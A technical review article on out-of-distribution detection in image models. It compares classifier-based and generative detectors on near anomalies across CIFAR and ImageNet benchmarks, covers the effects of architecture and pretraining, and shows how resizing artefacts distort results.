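# Why classifiers beat unconditional generative models at detecting near anomalies, and when the gap might close

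## What are near anomalies, and how do classifiers and generative models detect them?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not belong to the kind of data a machine-learning model was trained on. For example, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, might be given a photograph of a camel from CIFAR-100, a sister set with a hundred classes of its own. Camel is not one of the ten classes, but the picture is a near anomaly because it has a good deal in common with the training data. It shows a four-legged animal, photographed in much the same way, at the same 32 by 32 pixels. A house number cropped from a street photograph is a far anomaly because its content, colours and edges are all unlike those of animals and vehicles.

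A plain classifier returns one of its ten labels in both cases, often with high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the example of a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying difficult cases with confidence when it should flag them for a person to examine. A detector flags such cases.

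### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution on which the detector trained, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other. Taken literally, this definition is too loose to be useful, since any two collections of photographs differ in some way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. A distribution is OOD if, for any share below 100 per cent, some region holds more than that share of its probability and none of the ID probability. In their example, a photograph of a car is OOD relative to a dataset of animals because a car paired with the label "car" has zero probability in that dataset.

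The regions in this definition contain pairs of an input and its label. A new class therefore always satisfies the definition, no matter how closely its pictures resemble those of the old classes, because its label is different. Much of the difficulty of detecting near anomalies arises because the detector receives only the picture, without the label.

Data can change when new classes appear, which researchers call semantic shift. It can also change through covariate shift, where the input changes but the correct label doesn't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples of covariate shift: added noise, a change from handwritten to typed characters, and a change from natural photographs to cartoons. Whether such inputs count as OOD is partly a matter of convention. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri,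 Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds of shift as OOD. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term for new classes, because a blurry dog is still a dog and a classifier should label it as one. Their convention is more useful here because the comparison between classifiers and generative models mostly concerns new classes.

In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ visibly in the type of image. If CIFAR-10 is the ID data, a camel photographed like a CIFAR-10 horse is near-OOD. House numbers are far-OOD because they differ in both respects, so a detector has more differences to use.

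"Anomaly" also has an older statistical sense. Li and colleagues note that anomaly and outlier detection look for inputs that differ markedly from the rest, and that such an input may be a rare member of the training distribution. A dog of a very unusual breed would be an anomaly in that sense but still ID for a CIFAR-10 model. Near and far anomalies, however, are always OOD.

### How AUROC measures a detector

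A detector gives each input a single number, its anomaly score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The best threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with misses, which varies by use. Researchers therefore usually compare detectors by a measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lax. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, the area under it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input.

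Suppose three ID images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD images at 0.7 and 0.9 each score higher than all three ID images, which accounts for six pairs. The one at 0.4 scores higher than two of the ID images, which adds two more. The OOD image therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 would miss one anomaly and raise one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.35 would catch all three anomalies with the same false alarm. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the threshold or multiplying every score by a hundred would not change it.

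An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 means the score separates the groups in the wrong direction. If the two groups in the example swapped places, the score would still separate them fairly well, but the AUROC would be 1/9. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

AUROC does not account for how rare anomalies are. When only one input in ten thousand is OOD, a detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of anomalies. A third common metric is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of ID inputs.

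### Detectors built on classifiers

A classifier learns from images with labels. Its output is p(y|x), a probability for each known class y given the input x, and training raises the probability of the correct label. Most of the network serves to turn the image into features, the list of numbers f(x) at its last inner layer. The final layer then computes a raw score for each class c, called a logit, from a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

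p(y = c | x) = exp(w_c · f(x) + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j · f(x) + b_j)

The softmax denominator sums over only the known classes, so a CIFAR-10 model's ten probabilities always add up to one, leaving none for "something else". A detector built on such a network has to infer novelty indirectly, from either the outputs or the features.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest sign available, the maximum softmax probability. Written so that higher means more anomalous, the score is

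S(x) = 1 − max_c p(y = c | x)

If a dog photograph gets 0.97 for "dog", its anomaly score is 0.03. If the camel gets 0.55 for "horse" and 0.40 for "deer", its score is 0.45, so the detector ranks it as more suspicious. The method works as long as ID inputs generally get higher top probabilities than OOD inputs, even if the probabilities themselves are untrustworthy. For example, when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class still received a probability of 91 per cent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their work with coining the name "out-of-distribution detection" and showing that a model of p(y|x) can detect OOD inputs without a model of p(x). Later variants use the logits directly. The energy score, −log Σ_c exp(logit_c), keeps information about the overall size of the logits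 that the softmax removes.

The features hold more than the outputs do, since ten probabilities are a heavy compression of several hundred numbers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class. Their method takes an already trained classifier and passes the training images through it once more. For each class c it computes the mean feature vector μ_c over that class's N_c images, and then one covariance matrix V, shared by all the classes, which records how features scatter around their class means:

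μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i in class c} f(x_i)

V = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in class c} (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ

The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

S(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where ID features vary less. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and an input deviates from the class mean by 2 in each. The first deviation adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score and the second adds 2²/0.25 = 16. Euclidean distance would treat them alike, although the second is far more unusual. Lee and colleagues also refine the method by slightly changing the input before scoring, which widens the difference between ID and OOD inputs, and by taking a weighted sum of the scores from several layers.

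This score is also a density estimate. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance V, then half the squared distance, plus a constant, is the negative log-density of the features under the closest class. So the classifier-based Mahalanobis detector and an unconditional generative model both estimate densities, but the detector does so over a few hundred features that a network learned from labels, while the generative model does so over thousands of raw pixel values.

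The Gaussian assumption is open to doubt. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on classifier features and found that those of each class were not normally distributed. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. They divide every feature vector by its length, so that only its direction counts, giving z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖. For a new input they compute the distance from its z to the z of every training image, sort these distances, and take the k-th smallest:

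S(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th nearest training feature. An input in a well-populated part of feature space has many close neighbours and a low score. One in an empty part has to reach far for its k-th neighbour. Using the k-th neighbour in place of the very nearest keeps a stray training image from making an empty region look populated; Sun and colleagues set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. They place the threshold so that a high fraction of ID data, typically 95 per cent, passes, and this takes no OOD examples. The distance calculation does not use labels at all. In the classifier-based version, labels matter only because they shaped the features.

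### Detectors built on generative models

An unconditional generative model learns p(x), the distribution of the images themselves, without class labels such as "dog" or "truck". Many such models can also generate new images from that distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) points out that unconditional generative detectors have a practical advantage because they do not need the labelled in-distribution data that discriminative detectors typically require. This also makes comparisons between the two kinds uneven, since the classifier has been trained with information that the generative model never received.

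The most direct anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood,

S(x) = −log p(x)

where the likelihood p(x) is the probability density that the model assigns to the input. Training raises the average log-likelihood of the training images. Because a density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, the model can raise it in one place only by lowering it elsewhere, and the hope is that anomalies fall where it is low. The score also has a reading in terms of compression. A model that gives an image a higher likelihood can encode it in fewer bits, so −log p(x) corresponds to the length of the image's code. Models built for this purpose include PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time from the pixels before it, and Glow, which transforms an image reversibly into simple random noise.

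Diffusion models, now a leading family of image generators, learn by removing noise. The recipe in general use comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Each training step begins with a random training image x, a random noise level t between 1 and 1,000, and a random noise pattern ε of the same size as the image. The three combine into a corrupted image,

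x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. When a_t is 0.25, for instance, the picture survives at half strength under noise at 87 per cent strength. The network, called the denoiser, receives x_t and t and outputs a guess at the noise, ε̂(x_t, t). Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, t)‖². After many such steps the model can generate: it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a picture remains.

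Ho and colleagues show that the squared errors from this training, with a particular weight for each noise level, form the main part of an upper bound on −log p(x), so a diffusion model supplies an approximate likelihood score. In practice they drop the weights, which reduces the emphasis on the lowest noise levels and gives better-looking samples but worse likelihoods.

A diffusion model also offers a second type of score, reconstruction error. The detector corrupts the input, lets the model restore it, and measures how far the restoration r(x) is from the original:

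S(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖

or some other measure of difference, such as one designed to match human judgements of similarity. The reasoning is that a model trained only on ID images restores towards what it has learned. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applies it to scans, with one model for brains and another for abdomens: an ID scan should come back in high quality and an OOD scan should come back poorly.

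If too little noise is added, most of the input survives, and the model may restore an anomaly almost as well as a normal image. Too much noise leaves almost nothing of the input, so the model produces some other ID image, which differs from the input even when the input was normal. To avoid choosing a single level, Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, noise each input to a range of levels, restore every copy, and use all the restoration errors to classify the input. They illustrate this by giving a face and a house number to a model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. Other methods corrupt the image differently, for instance by masking part of it for the model to fill in.

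A detector's training method and scoring rule are separate choices. A Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance works on the features of any network, and Heng and colleagues cite detectors that compute such distances on features from autoencoders, which learn to compress and restore images without labels. If a generative model detects near anomalies badly, the cause may therefore be what it learned or the scoring rule used.

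### The standard near-OOD tests

Most recent comparisons use the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmarks. Each benchmark treats one dataset as ID and several others, which share no classes with it, as OOD. The published near-OOD figure is the average AUROC over the datasets in the near group.

| ID data | ID classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
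| CIFAR-100 | 100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suit a near-OOD test because both are subsets of an older collection, Tiny Images, so their classes differ but their pictures were collected in much the same way. Each has 50,000 training images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection with 200 classes. Some of these overlap with CIFAR's, so Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 of its images. The far group consists of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns and scenes. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older test sets because resizing had left artefacts that made detection trivial.

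The ImageNet tests are much larger. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in a thousand classes, and another 45,000 images serve as the ID test data. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of the wider ImageNet-21K collection that are not in ImageNet-1K. NINCO is smaller and cleaner. According to *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024), people checked all of its 5,879 images, in 64 classes, to make sure that none shows an object from an ImageNet-1K class. Earlier test sets included such images, which penalise a detector for correctly classifying them as ID. Both sets remain in use, for example in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

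ImageNet-200 lets researchers run experiments with less compute. It keeps 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes and uses the same OOD sets. It is easy to confuse with TinyImageNet, which also has 200 classes, and Heng and colleagues treat the two as names for the same dataset in an appendix. Zhang and colleagues list them separately. ImageNet-200 has the classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings, and serves as ID data, while TinyImageNet appears only as an anomaly set for the CIFAR models.

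"Near" has a slightly different meaning in each half of the table. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by content. They found that approach ambiguous for ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, so they sorted by difficulty instead and put the sets on which existing detectors did worse in the near group. All the detectors they tested start from a classifier, so the near group for ImageNet was selected for being hard for classifier-based detectors, not for generative models. Any bias this introduces into the comparison would be against the classifiers.

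OpenOOD v1.5 includes no detector based on a generative model of images, partly because such detectors often need their own architectures and training procedures. Their scores on these tests have to come from separate papers, which do not always use the same datasets or image sizes.

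## How large is the gap, and does it hold across architectures?

Few researchers have tested a generative detector and classifier-based detectors on the same near anomalies. Heng and colleagues did so in an appendix to the paper on their detector, DiffPath, where they note that near anomalies are not a standard test for generative methods. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, DiffPath averaged an AUROC of 0.607 over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, while the nearest-neighbour distance on classifier features averaged 0.907. Given one ID image and one anomaly, DiffPath therefore misranks about 39 pairs in 100, and the classifier-based detector about 9.

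On another ID dataset the order reversed. DiffPath scored 0.845, and the best of four classifier-based scores was 0.818. The strength of either result as evidence depends on what DiffPath measures and which classifiers it was compared with.

### What DiffPath measures

Most generative detectors need a new model for each ID dataset. DiffPath uses a single unconditional diffusion model for all of them, in this comparison one trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. It relies on a deterministic version of the noising process. Instead of adding random noise, it lets the denoiser's noise estimate decide where the image moves next, and ten such steps carry the image to something close to pure noise. The path obeys

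dx̄_t = ε̂(x_t, t) dγ_t

where x̄_t is the noised image x_t after a rescaling and γ_t is a number that grows with the noise level. The estimate ε̂ is thus the path's rate of change, and the difference in ε̂ from one step to the next approximates its curvature. Heng and colleagues expect both quantities to differ between distributions, because different kinds of image have different distances to travel to the same noise.

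They support this with a theorem that the divergence between two distributions equals a weighted sum, over noise levels, of the squared differences between their ideal noise estimates, provided that adding noise turns both distributions into the same noise distribution. The theorem assumes an exact model for each distribution, but DiffPath uses one model for both. The support for this substitution is empirical, since the ImageNet model also turns images that weren't in its training data into something close to pure noise.

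Heng and colleagues' simplest score is the overall size of the curvature, √(Σ_t ‖∂_t ε̂‖²). It does not separate CIFAR-10 images from their negatives (AUROC 0.500), because flipping the sign of every pixel value mirrors the path and leaves the size of its curvature unchanged. The full version sums the components of ε̂, their squares and their cubes over all pixels and steps, then does the same for ∂_t ε̂, which gives six numbers per image. The odd powers preserve the sign, and the AUROC on negatives rises to 0.994. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians to the six numbers of the ID training images and count an input as an anomaly if it has low density under the mixture.

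The scoring rule reduces an image with 12,288 pixel values to six sums. Each sum covers the whole image, so it doesn't record where a value arose. This leaves little room for information about which object the image shows. The score of 0.607 therefore applies to this one scoring rule, and a different use of the same diffusion model might do better.

Changing the model's training data hardly helps. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, DiffPath scores 0.580 with a model trained on ImageNet, 0.590 with one trained on celebrity faces, 0.579 with one trained on house numbers and 0.604 with one trained on CIFAR-10 itself. A network with random weights already scores 0.538.

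### Was the reversal real?

Heng and colleagues treat TinyImageNet and ImageNet-200 as one dataset, so the name of their other ID set doesn't establish which of the two they used. The classifier baselines used ImageNet-200, because their scores of 0.808, 0.787, 0.816 and 0.818 match the ImageNet-200 column that Zhang and colleagues published, and the anomalies, SSB-hard and NINCO, also belong to that benchmark. Heng and colleagues refer readers to the OpenOOD code for details, so DiffPath probably ran on ImageNet-200 as well. If it ran on the already shrunk TinyImageNet images instead, DiffPath and the classifiers had different ID data, and differences in resizing alone could have raised DiffPath's score.

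The four baselines were the most recent methods in their benchmark category, but not the strongest. The table below compares DiffPath with a wider selection of Zhang and colleagues' results, all obtained with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC | ImageNet-200, near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | 0.607 | 0.845 |
| *Baselines in the DiffPath comparison* | | |
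| KL matching | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.787 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.816 |
| DICE | 0.783 | 0.818 |
| *Other classifier-based detectors* | | |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.833 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.837 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.826 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.842 | 0.619 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 0.604 | 0.543 |
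| Outlier exposure (trains on extra OOD images) | 0.948 | 0.848 |

On ImageNet-200, the maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest score, beats all four of the chosen baselines. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, does slightly better at 0.837. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the classifier with RegMixup, a method that adds blends of training images, the maximum softmax probability reached 0.841. This result reduces DiffPath's lead over classifiers that saw no OOD images in training from 0.027 to 0.004. Outlier exposure beats DiffPath, but it trains on images from the 800 ImageNet classes outside the ID set.

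A difference of 0.004 is close to a tie, and Heng and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs. The task also suits DiffPath in some ways. Its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, which probably included the ID classes but not those of SSB-hard and NINCO, and those two datasets were selected to be hard for classifiers. Even so, a detector trained without labels performed about as well as ordinary classifiers on photographs of 200 classes, which is unexpected given the CIFAR-10 result.

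On CIFAR-10, the wider selection makes the gap larger. RotPred, which trains the classifier to recognise rotations as well as classes, scores 0.927 without any OOD images, and outlier exposure scores 0.948. But training with labels does not guarantee a good detector, and how the detector uses the network can matter as much as how the network was trained. The Mahalanobis distance summed over several layers of the classifier scores 0.604, no better than DiffPath. Using only the last layer of the same network raises the score to 0.842, but on ImageNet-200 the last-layer distance scores only 0.619.

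### The gap across families of generative model

Heng and colleagues also list scores for thirteen generative detectors other than DiffPath on a single dataset pair, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. The flow-based scores all come from Glow, the reversible model described earlier.

| Family | Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Likelihood ratio against a background model | 0.520 |
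| Flow | WAIC, a score from an ensemble of likelihoods | 0.532 |
| Flow | Typicality test | 0.548 |
| Flow | Density of states | 0.571 |
| Flow | Input complexity | 0.736 |
| Energy-based | IGEBM | 0.500 |
| Energy-based | VAEBM | 0.620 |
| Energy-based | Improved contrastive divergence | 0.830 |
| Diffusion | Input complexity | 0.519 |
| Diffusion | Negative log-likelihood | 0.521 |
| Diffusion | Reconstruction from many noise levels | 0.536 |
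| Diffusion | Filling in masked regions (LMD) | 0.604 |
| Diffusion | Size of the noise estimate at several levels (MSMA) | 0.615 |

Eleven of the thirteen scores lie between 0.50 and 0.62. The weakness is specific to near anomalies. Good generative detectors that do little better than guessing on CIFAR-100 keep up with classifiers on far anomalies. MSMA scores 0.957 when the anomalies are house numbers and 1.00 when they are faces. Density of states, which measures how typical a model's statistics are of ID data, scores 0.955 and 0.995 on the same sets. The nearest-neighbour classifier score averages 0.930 on the far group of the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

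Differences among the diffusion scores are hard to interpret. In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can depend on the choice of pretrained model, the noise levels and the computation spent on each image. LMD, for example, runs its network 10,000 times per image, while MSMA runs its network ten times. The list also predates newer detectors such as EigenScore. Still, none of the listed diffusion methods comes near 0.9, however much computation it uses.

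The input complexity method corrects a model's likelihood for how easily an ordinary compression program can shrink the image. It scores 0.736 with Glow, well above the other flow-based methods, but 0.519 with a diffusion model. The gain evidently depends on both the model and the correction.

The energy-based models need more explanation because they span the widest range. Such a model gives every image a single number, its energy E(x), and defines

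p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the total probability one. Nobody can compute Z for images, but ranking inputs does not require it, since low energy always means high density. Contrastive divergence, the usual training method, lowers the energy of real training images and raises that of images the model itself generates. It uses no class labels. An improved version of the method, by Du and colleagues in 2021, accounts for the score of 0.830.

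The 0.83 on CIFAR-100 shows that learning p(x) without labels does not in itself make near anomalies undetectable. That figure also exceeds the near-OOD averages of several classifier-based detectors on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, including KL matching and DICE. The narrower question is why flows and diffusion models do so badly with the scores researchers usually draw from them. Architecture and training method evidently make a large difference even among models that share the same formula for p(x), since IGEBM scores exactly 0.500.

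There are reasons for caution about the 0.83, which is a single result on one pair of datasets. Heng and colleagues reran several diffusion baselines themselves, but their entries for the energy-based models are incomplete, which suggests those numbers come from the original papers. The 0.83 is also still below the 0.88 to 0.91 that the better classifier scores reach.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

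The classifier results so far come from one convolutional network. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, so their early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information across all the patches.

In 2021 transformers seemed to have a decisive advantage. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, the best published AUROC was about 0.85, and Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raised it to 0.96. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled photograph collection, fine-tuned them on the CIFAR training set, and computed the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer's features. To estimate how well a person would do, they sorted the images themselves and also reached about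 0.96. (That version of the task was somewhat easier, because they had to remember only the ten classes of CIFAR-10.)

| Network, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Type | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | Convolutional | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| BiT R101x3 | Convolutional, deeper and wider | 0.901 | 0.946 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.955 | 0.984 |
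| R50+ViT-B/16 | Convolutional layers, then transformer | 0.962 | 0.985 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Neither | 0.953 | 0.979 |

All five networks were pretrained on the same data but differ in size. Size alone cannot explain the ranking, because the larger BiT network has more parameters than ViT-B/16 but a lower score. Accuracy cannot explain it either, because that BiT network classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B/16 (91.6 against 91.0 per cent). Attention is not the cause, since MLP-Mixer, which has none, nearly matches the transformer. Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT.

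The gap also depends on the choice of score. With the maximum softmax probability, the smaller BiT network scores 0.859 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, only 0.03 above the best energy-based model. With the Mahalanobis distance on its features, the same network scores 0.955. The measured gap between classifiers and generative models can therefore range from 0.03 to more than 0.4, depending on which method from each group is used.

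### Comparisons that hold data and size fixed

Later studies found no general advantage for transformers. Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with two transformers, Swin-T, which is close to it in size, and ViT-B/16, which has more than three times as many parameters. All three were trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The transformers classified the ID images about five percentage points more accurately but did not detect anomalies noticeably better. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet, did much worse on the transformers. Both alter unusually large or small feature values, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers have fitted most scores to the behavior of convolutional networks. The relative Mahalanobis distance, however, worked much better on the transformers than on the ResNet.

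A comparison on very different images suggests that convolutional networks have an advantage. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed millions of small objects, mostly foods, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. In one task, the ID classes are twelve kinds of wheat and the near anomalies are a wide range of other foods. They trained a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer from scratch on the same pictures, and the ResNet-18 generally detected anomalies better. However, the ResNet-18 has 11.6 million parameters and the transformer has 4.5 million. Larger transformers and more modern convolutional networks did not consistently beat the ResNet-18.

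The closest match in size comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which built an unusually hard near-OOD set from labelling errors in ImageNet itself. For example, one picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish that ImageNet has no class for. Two or three annotators checked each candidate, leaving 655 images. These came through the same collection process as the ID data, so a detector cannot exploit differences between sources.

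Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on each of eight classifiers. Three of the classifiers have between 87 and 89 million parameters, were pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and reach almost the same accuracy. Their best AUROCs are 0.779 for SwinV2-B (a transformer), 0.803 for ConvNeXt-B (a convolutional network), and 0.814 for ViT-B/16 (a transformer). The convolutional network falls between the two transformers, and the full range is 0.035, about a tenth of the gap between DiffPath and the nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10. The comparison is imperfect because the networks take images at different resolutions, and picking the best of 21 scores on the test images inflates all three AUROCs.

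On medical images, by contrast, *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) reports a clear overall advantage for ViT-Small over ResNet-50, a network of roughly equal size. Both learned without labels, so the result is better evidence about how well the architectures suit that kind of training than about classifiers.

Most other surveys cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Li and colleagues evaluated 54 pretrained models with nine architecture types and six pretraining setups, a range useful for showing that a failure is widespread. But their comparison of scale runs from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K to a giant transformer trained on 142 million images without labels, so size, architecture, data and training objective all change at once.

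Detection performance varies with the training recipe even when the architecture and dataset are the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different augmentation, schedules and objectives. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76 per cent, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined slightly. Recipes that blend images or regularise heavily raised accuracy but narrowed the range of the logits, which pushed the scores of ID and OOD inputs closer together.

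In their statistical breakdown, the particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Comparing one ResNet checkpoint with one transformer checkpoint, using one score, is therefore weak evidence about architecture. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is also weak evidence, because their networks were trained with different recipes.

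### How much does pretraining contribute?

Pretraining has a larger and more consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues kept the architecture fixed at ViT-Base and compared a version trained only on ImageNet-1K with DINOv2, which had first learned from a much larger unlabelled collection. A linear classifier on DINOv2's features did better on both near and far anomalies. CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, gave no clear result on near anomalies. Labels during pretraining helped in Fort and colleagues' experiments. A ViT pretrained with labels scored 0.931 and a self-supervised one scored 0.888, at almost equal accuracy on CIFAR-100. More recent encoders have narrowed that difference. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 0.943 on the same pair of datasets with no labels at all.

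The best current results on the ImageNet benchmark come from large pretrained classifiers. Zhang and colleagues' best near-OOD average for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K was 0.822. Rozumnyi and colleagues report 0.967 on NINCO and 0.927 on SSB-hard for EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters. Its pretraining combined a self-supervised stage with training on ImageNet-21k labels. Size alone does not guarantee a better score. On Rozumnyi and colleagues' own harder set, DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion parameters and uses no labels until its final linear layer, scores 0.810, compared with 0.842 for EVA02-L.

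Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the anomalies. The SSB-hard classes come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K labels may already recognise the categories it is supposed to find novel. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl and colleagues raise the same concern about another test set drawn from ImageNet-21K. The concern also applies to Fort and colleagues' CIFAR results, because ImageNet-21K includes everyday objects such as cars and dogs. Images from these categories are still OOD for the fine-tuned classifier, but pretraining gives it an advantage over a model trained only on ID data.

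Classifiers without pretraining offer a fairer comparison with generative models. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only on CIFAR-10's training images, and the better detection methods using its outputs and features average 0.88 to 0.91 on near anomalies. DiffPath's diffusion model, trained on CIFAR-10 without the labels, scores 0.604 on CIFAR-100. Large-scale pretraining widens the gap on this benchmark, but most of the gap is already present with a small convolutional network trained from scratch.

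## How much do image-processing traces distort the benchmarks?

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make an unusually clean test because their pictures have the same size and come from the same collection. In most other pairs of datasets, the pictures began at different sizes and were resized or compressed by different software. These operations leave traces in the pixels, so a detector can separate two datasets without using anything the pictures show. Two datasets can therefore be similar in content but easy to tell apart by pixel statistics. Generative detectors probably gain most from this, because many of their scores add up pixel-level quantities over the whole image.

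### The resizing experiment

Heng and colleagues measured the effect on their own detector, DiffPath, which uses an ImageNet diffusion model that takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarging the 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 images to that size by interpolation blurs them, while shrinking CelebA's larger photographs of faces does not. With this resizing, DiffPath separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999. When Heng and colleagues first shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets, so that both had the same blur, the AUROC dropped to 0.502.

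| ID data | OOD data | Simple resizing | Matched resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 0.942 | 0.850 |

Seven of the twelve pairs had combined an enlarged dataset with a shrunken one, and AUROC fell on all seven. AUROC did not change on pairs where both datasets are 32 pixels wide, so resizing does not contribute to DiffPath's weak result on CIFAR-100.

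The experiment shows that a nearly perfect score can depend entirely on blur, but it does not measure near-OOD detection directly, because faces are far anomalies for a CIFAR-10 model. The score of 0.502 is also specific to one diffusion model, and DiffPath scores 0.897 on the same pair with a model trained on CelebA at 32 pixels.

The problem is older than diffusion detectors. For years, researchers tested CIFAR classifiers on shrunken copies of ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. *CSI* (2020) reports that faulty image operations had added artificial noise to these copies. As evidence, it shows that a score based only on how much neighbouring pixels differ, with no neural network, detected the noisy copies but failed on corrected versions.

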